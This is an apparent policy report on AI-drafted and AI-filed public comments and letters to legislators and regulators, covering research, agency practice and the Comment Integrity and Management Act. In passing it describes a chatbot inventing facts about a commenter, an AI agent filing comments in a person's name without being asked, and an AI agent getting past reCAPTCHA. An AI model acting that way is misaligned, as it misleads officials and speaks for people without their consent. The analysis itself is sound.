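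mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from a British charity that builds websites for dealing with government, predicts this decline. It warns that volume will become a steadily worse measure of strength of feeling as more people use AI. How fast that happens depends on how many indifferent people respond to an easier process, and the fiftyfold increase in the example may be far too high. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite a Boston app for requesting city services that raised the number of reports by 33%. If letters from the indifferent rose by only that much, the signal would barely change.

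The same paper lists 84 recent surges in demand on governments that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, including surges in responses to public consultations in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to know how much of any surge AI caused. In almost all of the surges, people had a chatbot write the text and then handled the rest of the process by hand. This is degree 2 on the scale of delegation, so the effort required was still well above zero.

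### What legislators' offices reward

Congressional staff say they prefer messages that took some effort. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) draws on nine surveys of staff between 2004 and 2015, with nearly 1,200 responses. It comes from the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices and trains citizens to lobby them. The foundation asked staff how much influence various approaches might have on a boss who had not reached a firm decision. In 2015, 94% thought visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence. The figure for individualised emails was 92%, according to a summary on the Justice Roundtable's website.

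Mass-produced messages did much worse. In an earlier survey that the advocacy group RESULTS describes, 90% of staff said individualised letters had some or a lot of influence, while only 1% said form emails or letters had a lot. These figures exaggerate the gap because only the 90% includes people who answered "some". Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* reports a similar preference for personal messages in state legislative offices, though its sample may not represent the whole country.

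Staff gave these opinions about a hypothetical undecided legislator before chatbots existed. The opinions also don't show whether offices reward effort or content. In the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys, 79% of staff said a constituent's personal story would be helpful, but only 18% often received one. 91% wanted to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often found out. If staff want the story, software that got Brandt to mention the plume would make her letter more useful, even though it saved her work. But if they want proof that she cares, it would make the letter less informative.

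The British website WriteToThem forwards messages to MPs and councillors but blocks identical ones. Its *Questions and answers* quotes a parliamentary researcher, who says that when fifty similar messages arrive at once, the MP learns only that somebody has persuaded fifty people to send them. The researcher says fifty people who write in different ways over a month have more effect. Blocking identical text made sense when copying was the easy way to write to an MP, but the filter would let through fifty letters that a chatbot had worded differently.

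In a 2020 field experiment, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators could spot such letters. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to roughly 7,200 state legislators, and treated a reply as a sign that the office had found the email credible.

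Brookings reports that legislators' response rates to AI-written and human-written letters differed by only 2% overall and were virtually identical on gun control and health. Legislators answered the AI's letters on education slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. They answered its letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes less often, but only by about 4%. Some of the AI's letters were recognizable as machine-written, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father.

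Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the experiment's result probably understates how hard it is to tell AI-written letters from human ones. It suggests that offices credited senders with effort nobody had made. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, since an office can answer every letter without acting on any of them. The senders were also fictitious, so the experiment doesn't show how an office would treat a letter it knew AI had written for a real constituent.

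Offices have since become more suspicious. One Labour MP's office estimates that about half the emails it receives now involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). McCabe thinks that anyone who works with language models can recognise the models' writing on sight by its balanced paragraphs and confidence. The 2020 results are a reason to doubt that, and readers outside politics also seem too trusting. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* finds that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI.

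### Who can spare half an hour

Effort was never a reliable measure of how much people care. Half an hour is harder to spare for Brandt, who gets up before dawn, than for a retired lawyer, who will also write a better letter in that time. Neblo reports that Americans with college degrees are more likely to contact elected officials. Among people in the 2025 survey who had not contacted their representatives, more than 47% said that doing so was too difficult or took too long. Most respondents thought it was hard to make their views known to members of Congress, and only those with postgraduate education were evenly divided.

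The worked example can show this bias too. Suppose that half of the 2,000 people who care intensely have free evenings. If 80% of that half and 20% of the other half write the half-hour letter, the legislator still gets 1,000 letters, but 800 come from people with free evenings. If sending a letter took one tap, 60% of each group might do it. The legislator would then hear equally from both groups, but their 1,200 letters would be mixed in with 4,900 from people who hardly care.

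Detecting AI by its style could make the inequality worse. McCabe looks for several signs, including vocabulary that doesn't match the education or background of the person named on the letter. A bus driver who writes like a lawyer will arouse suspicion, while a lawyer who used the same chatbot will not. Yet Local Government Lawyer, discussing complaints and information requests to public bodies, points out that people who struggle to write formal letters have the most to gain from AI.

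Form letters reduced the effort of writing long before chatbots did, and staff learned to discount them because they were easy to recognise. AI-written letters can't be recognised the same way, so an office that wants to discount letters that took little effort may end up discounting all of them, including the one Brandt spent her Sunday afternoon writing.

Governments could make taking part require effort again by charging fees or making people appear in person. Schmitz and colleagues find that such measures are the quickest to introduce but often make access less equal. A defender of the effort argument should therefore look for a requirement that depends less on schooling. A short phone call might work, since it takes some time but no writing skill, and more than 70% of the people in Neblo's survey agreed that people like them would like to talk with members of Congress about important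 issues. The retired lawyer would still find it easier to spare ten minutes during office hours.

### Software that helps people think

Mill's concern was whether people exercise their judgement, which the five degrees of delegation don't measure directly. At degree 1, Brandt could quickly write 300 angry words and have a chatbot correct the spelling. At degree 2, she could spend an hour challenging the claims in a draft and change her mind. Someone who accepts Mill's argument should prefer the second, even though software did more of the writing.

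*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to support this kind of thinking by helping people read and question laws and policies about AI, using a library of 3,653 documents. Users can ask about a bill, open the passage behind each answer, and choose a "lens", such as civilian, policymaker or philosopher, to change the perspective of the explanation. A separate tool suggests amendments, and the user decides which to keep.

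The researchers tried the system with 24 people aged 18 to 24, most of whom used AI often and knew almost nothing about the two bills in the study. For each bill, participants read the text alone for three minutes and explored it with the AI for nine. The researchers then hid the AI and gave them seven minutes to answer questions aloud, including what they would change.

Participants mostly asked how the bills would work in practice. One wanted to know what would happen to people's data after a 60-day retention period, and another asked what "AI" meant in a bill on hiring. Drafters could use questions like these, which the participants had to put into words without help. One participant said the software had been useful for gathering information, but "I was the one who was making my own thoughts".

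That participant may have been right, but the software had more influence than some users noticed. The person who asked about the 60 days had followed a prompt the system suggested. Most participants preferred having the lenses, which saved time, though one found there was more room to think without them. Participants also trusted answers because they came with citations, which they seldom opened. One praised the citations as a way to cross-check the answers, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here."

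Neblo describes a similar risk in research comparing AI-led interviews with ordinary surveys. AI can help people give fuller reasons for their views, but the conversation may also change those views, and the researchers saw signs of polarisation in later answers. A tool that helped Brandt think about the glass factory could therefore also push her towards a position.

Gaikwad and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so they can't tell whether the system improved anyone's judgement. They also did not test the drafting tool. Nothing depended on what the participants said, and one of them thought this had made a difference, as Mill would have expected. With a real say in the outcome, this participant would have chosen questions more carefully.

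## The case that it depends on how the submission is used

An engineer at the air agency can check whether the argument for night monitoring in Carol Brandt's comment is sound. A manager can add the comment to a tally of residents who want a stricter permit. An inspector can treat its description of the plume at half past four as eyewitness evidence, and a court may later treat the comment as the step that entitled Brandt to challenge the permit. Some people think each use requires something different from her, so no single rule can settle when an AI agent may speak in her name.

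Legal scholars have long distinguished between the different functions of public comments. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) identifies four functions of the procedure, including making rules accurate and making agencies accountable in court. This section groups submissions by what officials do with them, and it covers letters and petitions as well as comments.

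### Argument, count, testimony and signature

An argument's strength depends on its reasons, whoever supplied them. AI drafting can weaken those reasons, because a model can misquote a regulation or cite a study that does not exist. Having an AI send the comment mainly increases the number of comments to read. Brandt needs to have agreed that a comment on this subject could go out under her name, but she does not need to have approved every sentence, since nobody is relying on her as a source on the law.

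When officials count submissions, who sent them matters much more than how they are worded. The danger is that software can file twice for one person, or keep filing for someone who has changed her mind. People have sent duplicates without AI. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013) cites an analysis of emailed comments on two federal proposals, about mercury pollution and polar bears. More than half of the comments came from individuals who had sent a form comment at least twice, and some had sent more than 300. Brandt should be counted only once, and only if the submission states a position Brandt currently holds on this permit.

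Testimony concerns what happened to a particular person. Farina and colleagues call it "situated knowledge", meaning what people know from living with what an agency wants to regulate. They ran Regulation Room, a Cornell University website where the public could discuss proposed rules. When the Department of Transportation proposed electronic recorders for lorries, drivers on the site who already used similar systems said their dispatchers watched the data and pressed them to drive every permitted hour, even when it disrupted their sleep. An AI system can draw out such details, but it can also invent them. Brandt's chatbot wrote that she had children with asthma, which was false, so she has to approve each statement about her own life.

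The threat of prosecution, the usual deterrent against lying, works badly here. A notice on Regulations.gov warns that knowingly making a materially false statement in a comment is a federal offence, although Brookings knew of no prosecution for doing so. If Brandt's agent made up the children and she never read the comment, she did not knowingly say anything false, and nobody can prosecute the software.

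A signature matters when the law attaches a consequence to it. Ballot petitions and sworn statements are the obvious examples, but a permit comment can also have legal effects. Under Title V, states must let anyone who took part in the public comment process ask a state court to review the permit. Who drafted the text matters little here. Sending it may be the legally significant act, so Brandt has to accept the consequence and agree in whatever form the law requires.

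| Use | What officials do with Brandt's comment | What AI could spoil | What Brandt must have agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Check whether a daylight inspection can detect smoke at night | The reasoning, through a misquoted rule or an invented study | A comment on this subject in her name |
| Count | Add her to the residents who want stricter monitoring | The total, through duplicates or a view she has dropped | This position on this permit, once |
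| Testimony | Treat the plume at 4:30 as an observation, and perhaps question her | The facts, through a wrong time or a plume she never saw | Each statement about what she saw |
| Signature | Accept her as someone who may challenge the permit in court | Her legal position, if a court decides that the filing was not hers | Taking part in the proceeding, in the form the law requires |

Brandt's January instruction satisfies the first row. It is doubtful for the second because she had not heard of this permit, and it fails the third because it left out the plume.

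### Should regulators count opinions?

Courts do not treat comments as votes. One federal appeals court wrote that commenters do not prevail "by sheer weight of numbers". Michael Herz, a professor at Cardozo Law School, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021). He thinks 50,000 identical submissions usually add nothing beyond what one would, and calls counting comments "a terrible way of aggregating preferences". Commenters are self-selected, so their number doesn't show what the public thinks. If agencies weigh only reasons, it hardly matters who wrote a comment, because staff can assess the argument without considering the name.

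Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objects in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) that many of the questions agencies decide are not technical. Scientists can estimate how many cancers a lower limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but they can't determine from their expertise how much risk is tolerable. Congress often leaves that choice to unelected officials. Mendelson argues that these officials should therefore consider the public's values, and she found that they seldom did.

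One of Mendelson's examples concerns jet skis at Assateague, a national seashore in Maryland and Virginia. In 2002 the National Park Service proposed to ban them from most of the seashore but allow them in two areas near towns. It received 7,600 comments, of which 7,264 were for a complete ban there and about 170 were for the proposal. In the final rule the agency discussed safety, crowding and technical matters, but according to Mendelson it never engaged with the demand for a ban. The law gives agencies little reason to engage with such demands. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant technical point, but Mendelson found no case in which a court had done so because the agency ignored the public's values.

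She does not want comments to decide the outcome. Her model is a 1997 proceeding about whether car dealers could install switches to turn off airbags. Some 600 members of the public wrote in, and almost all wanted the switches available to anyone. The road safety agency believed they had misjudged the danger, but the volume of comments prompted it to hold focus groups, which suggested that better information would reduce the public's fear of airbags. The agency still tightly restricted the switches, and it ran a public information campaign.

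On this account, a real person must stand behind a comment, but someone else may write it. Mendelson wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that an agency making rules on disability should care that a commenter uses a prosthetic leg. Yet she saw no reason to dismiss comments whose wording came from an advocacy group, as long as they convey the individual's view, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. This standard leaves ample room for AI drafting but rules out false names. *Should Mass Comments Count?* (Mendelson 2013) also proposed limits on filing the same comment repeatedly, and disclosure of the groups behind commenting websites.

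Farina and colleagues accept that rules involve values but deny that every preference deserves the same attention. They distinguish four kinds:

- A *spontaneous* preference is a quick reaction from someone who has not looked into the issue.
- A *group-framed* preference rests on information from an organisation the person identifies with.
- An *informed* preference follows exposure to reasonably full facts and to arguments on both sides.
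- An *adaptive* preference is an informed one that the person has adjusted to what is workable, as Brandt would if she wanted the factory gone but settled for a night camera.

Elections accept all four kinds of preference, because voters don't have to explain their choices. Rulemaking gets its legitimacy from reasons, so Farina and colleagues would give weight only to informed and adaptive preferences. Campaign emails mostly express group-framed preferences, which may change when people learn the facts. In one experiment, people who learned how little of the US budget goes to foreign aid switched from wanting to cut it to wanting to increase it.

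AI makes this test harder to apply. An official reading a short form letter can see that the sender may know little about the issue. But a model can expand Brandt's one-line instruction into a submission with cost estimates and a fair account of the factory's objections, making a spontaneous preference look informed. The official can still consider the reasons as arguments, but would be mistaken to take them as a sign that Brandt had weighed both sides.

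In *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, EPA's general counsel at the time and a colleague (Garbow and McDermott, 2014) rejected ranking kinds of participation. Asked which kind the government should value, they answered "All of it". Someone without the time or ability to analyse a rule may trust an environmental group to do it, and by signing the group's text she tells EPA that she finds its position persuasive. Such signatures don't make the analysis correct, but they show how widely people value it. Large numbers of them can also alert an agency to an interest it had overlooked.

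This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because no one in it thinks the majority of commenters should decide the outcome. Mendelson has the stronger argument on whether values are relevant, and Farina and colleagues are right that mass campaign emails are a poor measure of them. In the airbag proceeding, the agency respected both points by treating the comments as a sign that it should investigate, then learning more by other means. This approach can work even if some comments are duplicates or come from half-hearted senders, but not if very many are, because follow-up research such as focus groups costs money and software makes it easy to create a false impression of public concern.

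### Who is harmed by a false name

How serious false attribution is depends on the same dispute. The best-known case is the 2017 net neutrality proceeding, which drew well over twenty million comments. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* (Herz, 2020) reports that only about 800,000 were unique. Software submitted perhaps half of the rest under invented or stolen names.

If the Federal Communications Commission was reading comments for their reasons, millions of false names need not have changed its decision. According to Brookings, a study Herz co-wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States concluded that false attribution is less likely to mislead agencies than one might expect, because of how they evaluate comments. But it can still harm the person named. Someone filed a comment against the net neutrality rules in the name of Bode, who had defended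 an open internet for most of two decades. Consumerist's *FCC Has No Interest In Figuring Out Who Filed Fake Anti-Neutrality Comments* (2017) reports that the commission's answer dealt with how he could make sure the record reflected his views. Bode called the commission's indifference "downright depressing".

Others think the damage goes well beyond people like him. An article in ProMarket (2021) accused the Administrative Conference's researchers of trivialising fraud, partly by renaming fraudulent comments "malattributed", and of caring more about wasted staff time than about democracy. Herz's side has the stronger case when an agency uses a comment only as an argument, since a sound point about smoke is still sound under a stolen name. When the agency counts comments or treats them as testimony, the name is part of the evidence, so a false name also corrupts the decision.

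Bode's experience also shows a limit on how far the requirements can vary with the use. Even if no official would ever rely on Brandt's name, a comment she did not agree to attributes a view to her on the public record, and her brother-in-law at the factory can find it there. Every use therefore requires her permission, and only the scope of that permission varies.

### How often campaigns get what they ask for

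Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, and his colleagues studied what agencies do with organised comments. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) covers more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. For part of the analysis, they compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations, across 21 proposed rules. They checked what each one asked for against the final rule on five points, such as which businesses the rule covered and when they had to comply.

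EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). But it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign only three times. Changes in the final rules matched organisations' requests 42% of the time and campaigns' requests 26% of the time.

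The gap fits the claim that agencies weigh reasons. Campaign texts averaged 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition, while the organisations sent technical and legal analysis. But the gap does not prove the claim, because EPA may have been going to make a requested change anyway, and companies can influence an agency in ways besides commenting. The study also provides little evidence about the giant campaigns that make the news, because the median campaign had 408 submissions and only two had more than 500,000.

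However, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used an algorithm to compare comments with final rules and found that a financial regulator had taken account of organised public efforts (cited in Halpern 2014, *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*). Halpern, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, adds that a large response can protect a rule by warning political appointees that people are watching. Comparing proposed and final rules would miss that effect, because such a campaign succeeds if the rule stays the same.

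### When every comment seems worth reading

The campaigns Balla studied were easy to recognise because their texts were nearly identical. Agencies use software that groups comments by similar wording, so staff can read a form letter once and look separately at whatever individuals added. Brookings pointed out in 2023 that generative AI undermines this method by varying the wording.

Authorization does not solve the problem, because staff would still have to search all the comments for significant points even if every sender agreed and nobody broke the website's terms. Brookings worries that this could slow rulemaking, and notes that the tactic would appeal to anyone who wanted a rule delayed. Agencies that can no longer tell valid comments from malicious ones might also start discounting them all.

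Language models can now summarise and group the comments well enough, as Brookings suggested, so the harder part is checking them. If 300 comments on the glass factory describe smoke at night and 40 cite measurements, someone has to find out whether the smoke and the measurements are real.

Considering how a submission will be used suggests a way to reduce the staff's workload. A resident who only wants the air agency to know that she supports night monitoring should sign a common text. Garbow and McDermott observed that staff can easily group and count identical comments, and the shared wording shows that the comments have a common source. If an agent rewrites the text to look original, staff have to read a dubious argument when they could have counted a clear statement of support.

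### One comment, several readers

All this assumes that officials use comments the way they say they do. The Daily Signal's *EPA's Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule* quotes EPA's stated position that "the comment process is not a vote". But Lipton and Davenport reported that in March 2015 its administrator, Gina McCarthy, told a Senate committee that EPA had received more than a million comments on a proposed water rule and that nearly 90% were in favour. Webb (2025) reports in *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* that about 90% of the comments came from mass campaigns. Balla told Webb that the administration already knew what it would do and that the numbers gave it political cover.

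If Balla is right, the count did not shape the rule but did help to defend it. Farina and colleagues explain how one agency can both ignore numbers and use them. Career staff read the comments and draft the rule, while political appointees approve it and answer to the White House and Congress. Farina and colleagues find it implausible that appointees ignore a flood of comments, and think it proper for them to give it whatever political weight it carries. The engineer who reads Brandt's comment may therefore consider its argument, while the director considers how many comments came in. Neither Brandt nor her agent can know in advance which use will matter more.

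Testimony can also serve as a head count. In June 2023, EPA held a hearing in Baton Rouge on whether Louisiana should take over permits for wells that store carbon dioxide underground. Dozens of speakers said how long their families had lived in the state, why they loved it and how much it depended on oil and gas. Webb reports that Energy Citizens, a group funded by the American Petroleum Institute, had helped people write and rehearse. The speakers were real people and may have meant every word, but EPA could learn little about the wells from their family histories, and the speeches mainly showed how many people had turned out.

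Sometimes an agency should count testimony. In 2021 the US Education Department asked what had gone wrong with a programme that forgave public servants' student loans but had rejected 98% of applications. Herz found that about 28,000 of the 48,332 comments received by November repeated all or part of one general complaint about costs and red tape. He would have welcomed more specific repetition, because if 15,000 borrowers reported that the same instruction had misled them, the department would know it had a problem. An agent with access to a borrower's letters could identify that instruction better than most borrowers could. But the total would be informative only if the borrowers had run into the problem separately. If a campaign had told 15,000 agents to complain about the instruction, the total would mostly measure the campaign's reach.

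Given these overlaps, it makes more sense to apply a different standard to each part of a submission than to apply the strictest plausible standard to the whole. Under the strictest standard, Brandt would have to check every citation in a legal argument even though no official is relying on her for it, and many people in her position would give up. Herz suggested that the Education Department should have listed possible problems and asked borrowers which ones they had faced. An air agency could do something similar with a form that had one box for arguments, another for first-hand observations, and a question about whether the sender wanted to be counted for or against the permit.

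Brandt's agent could fill in the first box based on her January instruction. It would have to ask her about the second, and she would have to answer the last question for this permit. A director who wanted an impressive figure for a hearing could still count every submission, but anyone could compare that total with the number of people who had asked to be counted.

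## What agencies and legislatures require today

Existing American rules mostly concern the text of a comment or the act of sending it, and few mention whether the person named agreed. No American law requires an agency to separate a comment's arguments from its eyewitness claims, or to ask whether the sender wants to be counted.

### What the Administrative Procedure Act leaves open

Under section 553(c) of the act, an agency must give "interested persons" a chance to take part by submitting "written data, views, or arguments". Commenters don't have to write the submission themselves, send it personally or identify themselves. Federal Times' *How government lags in the who's who of public comments* (2019) reports, citing GAO, that a commenter could give the name "Anonymous Anonymous", type one letter in each required box or make up an address, and the website would still accept the comment.

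This fits the view that the requirements should depend on how officials use a comment, at least when they use it as an argument. The act also fits the view that consent is enough, because it counts companies and associations as persons, and these can only take part through others. It gives the least support to the view that people must speak for themselves.

The act is less clear about comments that nobody agreed to. Software is not a "person" under the act, so a comment that an AI agent filed on its own initiative arguably doesn't come from an interested person. But the act doesn't tell agencies to remove such comments, and staff would have reason to read one that contained good evidence.

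### A White House statement that lost its order

In November 2024, Richard Revesz, administrator of the White House office that reviews major federal rules (the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs), published a statement on three kinds of comment that people often confuse. Mass comments arrive in unusually large numbers, typically because a campaign has asked people to send something similar. Computer-generated comments are produced "in part or in full" by a tool such as generative AI. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not consent to them and may not know they exist.

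Under these definitions, only false attribution depends on whether the person agreed, which is what defenders of consent would want. Revesz said that generative AI might help people who were new to the process. He was concerned that computer-generated comments arriving in bulk could create practical problems for agencies.

The practical measures did less about consent than the definitions suggest. The statement contained no instruction for agencies to ask the people named in comments whether they had agreed. For mass comments, agencies got software that removes duplicates, which one agency used to cut 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. For computer-generated comments, Regulations.gov had a test meant to keep out bots, and the office was working on further checks. For falsely attributed comments, agencies were to keep monitoring the problem, and an informal working group would share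 tips.

In the statement, Revesz was reporting on work under Executive Order 14094, which President Biden issued in 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He also told two of his policy advisers to review what the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as needed. The statement is now on an archive of the Biden White House's website. Its definitions are still useful, but an agency official who cites it today is citing a former administration's account of its own plans.

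### How Regulations.gov treats software

The comment form on Regulations.gov still includes the test that Revesz mentioned. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes how to use the form. Commenters type or attach their comment, say whether it comes from an individual, an organisation or an anonymous sender, and complete a reCAPTCHA, which is meant to tell people from bots.

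The state agency handling the glass factory's permit has its own procedure, but Carol Brandt would use this form if EPA proposed a national rule on smoke monitoring. She could paste in a page written by a chatbot and tick the box. A neighbour could do the same under her name without asking her. The reCAPTCHA checks the website visitor but does not establish who wrote the comment or whether the person named on it agreed.

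For five years the site also accepted comments from software through a separate channel. When the General Services Administration (GSA) launched the redesigned site, it announced that reCAPTCHA would admit only "real people". In the same announcement it introduced a tool that let approved organisations post comments in bulk for their supporters. A supporter could fill in a form on a charity's website, and the charity's software would send the comment to the agency.

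The conditions for using this tool were the closest thing on the site to a consent rule. According to GSA, an organisation had to supply its address and tax number, and GSA checked that it was a genuine entity. The organisation also had to certify that it had gathered the comments lawfully and that, to the best of its knowledge, they represented "comments from real persons". It promised not to submit comments it had created under invented or stolen identities. If it broke these terms, GSA could disable its access.

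Even so, the terms did not define what a supporter had to agree to. An organisation could plausibly have met them with a standing instruction that a real supporter had lawfully given. It had to link to the proposed rule and to the site's terms, but it didn't have to show supporters the final text. GSA relied on the organisation's word for all of this. GSA also limited submissions to 500 requests an hour, so a campaign with 60,000 supporters would have needed at least 120 hours with a single access key.

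GSA switched the tool off in August 2025, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Individuals could still comment directly on Regulations.gov, but advocacy groups protested that most people have never heard of the site and would not take part without help. In a request for government records about the decision, the Center for Reproductive Rights (2026) pointed out that GSA had once promoted the tool as a way for groups to submit comments for their members. GSA's developer page still described the tool in August 2026, so the site's most detailed rules about whose comments software may submit applied to a tool developers could no longer use.

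Campaigns have adapted by having supporters submit comments themselves. Frontanes (2026), in *EveryAction*, describes the new procedure in a widely used campaign software package. The supporter fills in the group's form, clicks a button to copy a comment the group has already written, and follows a link to the right page of Regulations.gov to paste and submit it. Frontanes warns that groups can't be sure a supporter will finish.

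The result is an odd mixture of the three positions. The federal portal now expects a person to submit the comment, as those who want people to speak for themselves might wish, but that person need not have written or even read it. Pasting in a comment takes a minute and some attention, so it is slightly better evidence of agreement than a form filled in months earlier. Requiring this step also excludes people who would struggle with the website. An AI agent that can operate a browser might get past the reCAPTCHA, and some agencies accept comments by post or email, where nobody has to tick a box.

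### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress is considering a bill to put the human check into law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), on 13 July. Nine days later the House Oversight Committee approved a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). Both versions would amend the E-Government Act of 2002, which governs online dockets. They cover only comments on federal rules, so they would not affect Brandt's comment on the state permit, a letter to her senator or a petition.

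Under the first clause, when an electronic comment arrives, an agency would have to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", whether the comment "has been submitted by a human being". The bill has no rule for comments that fail this check, so an agency might reject them, publish them with a warning or treat them like any other.

The second clause concerns mass comments, which it defines as those in an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different signatories. Agencies would have to identify them as far as practicable and label the public copies in a form that both people and software can read. The words "substantively identical" matter because a chatbot can easily reword a campaign's text for each supporter. The bill leaves it to agencies and to guidance from the White House budget office to decide how different two comments must be to count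 as separate.

Computer-generated comments come under a looser rule. The bill defines them as comments whose substance is "primarily generated by computer software", including AI, "rather than by a human being". Revesz's definition was broader and included comments that a tool had only partly generated. Brandt's angry 300 words with spelling corrected by a chatbot would not be computer-generated under the bill, but would be under Revesz's definition if correcting spelling counts as generating part of a comment. The page and a half that a chatbot wrote from her one-sentence request would probably be computer-generated under both. A comment that combined her report of the plume at half past four with a legal argument from the software would be harder to classify, because the bill does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

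Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments, and would then publish it. Agencies would not have to label the comments. The budget office would have 240 days to issue its guidance, leaving agencies about four months to take it into account. GAO would have two years to recommend ways of recognising computer-generated comments and to estimate how common they are. Agencies would therefore have to settle their policies up to a year before GAO reported on how to recognise the comments those policies cover.

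Under another clause, nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider mass comments, but the bill has no such clause for computer-generated comments. An agency could read this omission as permission to give them less weight, although the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to respond to any significant point they raise.

### Two tests that ignore consent

The results of the bill's two tests depend on who sent a comment and who produced its substance, so comments that differ only in whether the named person agreed get the same results. The table applies the tests to a comment on a federal rule made in Brandt's name, taking "submitted" to mean "sent".

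| Who wrote it | Who sent it | Did Brandt agree? | "Submitted by a human being"? | Computer-generated? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Yes | Yes | No | Brandt writes and sends it |
| Human | Human | No | Yes | No | A neighbour writes and sends it in her name |
| AI | Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brandt reads a chatbot's draft and sends it |
| AI | Human | No | Yes | Yes | A campaign worker pastes in a chatbot's text and her name |
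| Human | AI | Yes | No | No | Brandt writes it and has her agent file it |
| Human | AI | No | No | No | Software files a neighbour's text in her name |
| AI | AI | Yes | No | Yes | Her agent writes and files it with her approval |
| AI | AI | No | No | Yes | Her agent writes and files it unasked |

The problem is clearest in the second and fifth rows. The neighbour's forgery passes both tests, but the words Brandt wrote herself and wanted EPA to read fail the first because she let software fill in the form.

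The bill could be read more generously, because it doesn't define "submitted". If software is only its user's instrument, as agency law treats it, then Brandt submitted the comment her agent filed, and the first test would be close to a consent test. But an agency would then have to find out whether she had authorized the filing, and a check at the moment of submission can normally detect only what is operating the form. The bill's supporters also seem to have intended the narrower meaning. When an earlier version came before the House, Higgins said that every comment should come from "a real person, not an automated program", according to the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024).

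A human check may be a reasonable substitute for consent, since it would stop someone from filing a million comments overnight under stolen names, and an agency can run it without contacting anybody. But if people come to use agents for ordinary paperwork, the check would turn away more and more comments that their senders had approved. It also wouldn't stop a forger who is willing to paste comments one at a time.

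### The missing sample clause

The committee removed one substantial provision from the text that the U.S. House of Representatives first received. The provision would have allowed an agency to publish a single representative copy of a mass comment, as long as the copy stated how many matching submissions the agency had received.

Agencies differ in how they post duplicate comments. OSHA posts every copy, except those its staff decide to restrict, and encourages campaign organisers to coordinate with its docket office in advance. EPA posts one sample along with the campaign's total. Marcum and Haddad found that EPA's proposed rule on which waters federal law protects had drawn 121,798 submissions by October 2026. EPA had posted 2,095 of them, including 47 records that each represented a mass campaign.

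Removing the permission would make the legality of EPA's practice less certain than under the original bill. It would not clearly forbid the practice, because the E-Government Act requires agencies to put comments online only "to the extent practicable".

The choice affects whether people can discover comments filed without their consent, an issue the debate over the bill has mostly overlooked. If an agency publishes every comment with the name attached, Brandt can search for hers and find a comment she never approved. If it publishes only one sample and a total, a forged comment in her name may sit in an internal file she will never see. Full publication is a clumsy safeguard, since few people search dockets for their own names and it exposes the views of people who did consent. But current rules give people like Brandt few other ways to find out.

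### From a voice vote to a party-line vote

The House passed a nearly identical version of this bill in May 2024, without a recorded vote, under a procedure for measures with broad support. Jamie Raskin, the Oversight Committee's senior Democrat, spoke for it and complained that agencies sometimes received "the same paragraph 100 times, 1,000 times, or 3,000 times". He accepted the sample clause because agencies would still have to give the number of comments, so the record would show the volume of public feeling. That version never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct under the title *Comment Integrity and Management Act*.

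The 2026 committee vote was 24 to 19. Only Republicans voted in favour and only Democrats voted against, according to Legis1, which tracks Congress. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) quotes Higgins saying that the new text addressed the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". He described finding repeated comments from false profiles, even before AI. James Comer, the committee's chairman, said the bill would give agencies flexibility to manage electronic comments. As of August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed no action after the committee vote.

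The arguments for the bill are stronger on bulk submissions than on individual help. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published its view of AI in comments two months before the vote. Skerry (2026) says in *Don't Believe the Hype* that the group does not want to prohibit people from using AI to write or edit their comments, or to restrict their ability to take part. It supports mass campaigns that work without AI and opposes bots that file fraudulent comments that don't reflect real Americans' views. It advises advocates to avoid vendors that use AI to generate comments until more is known about them.

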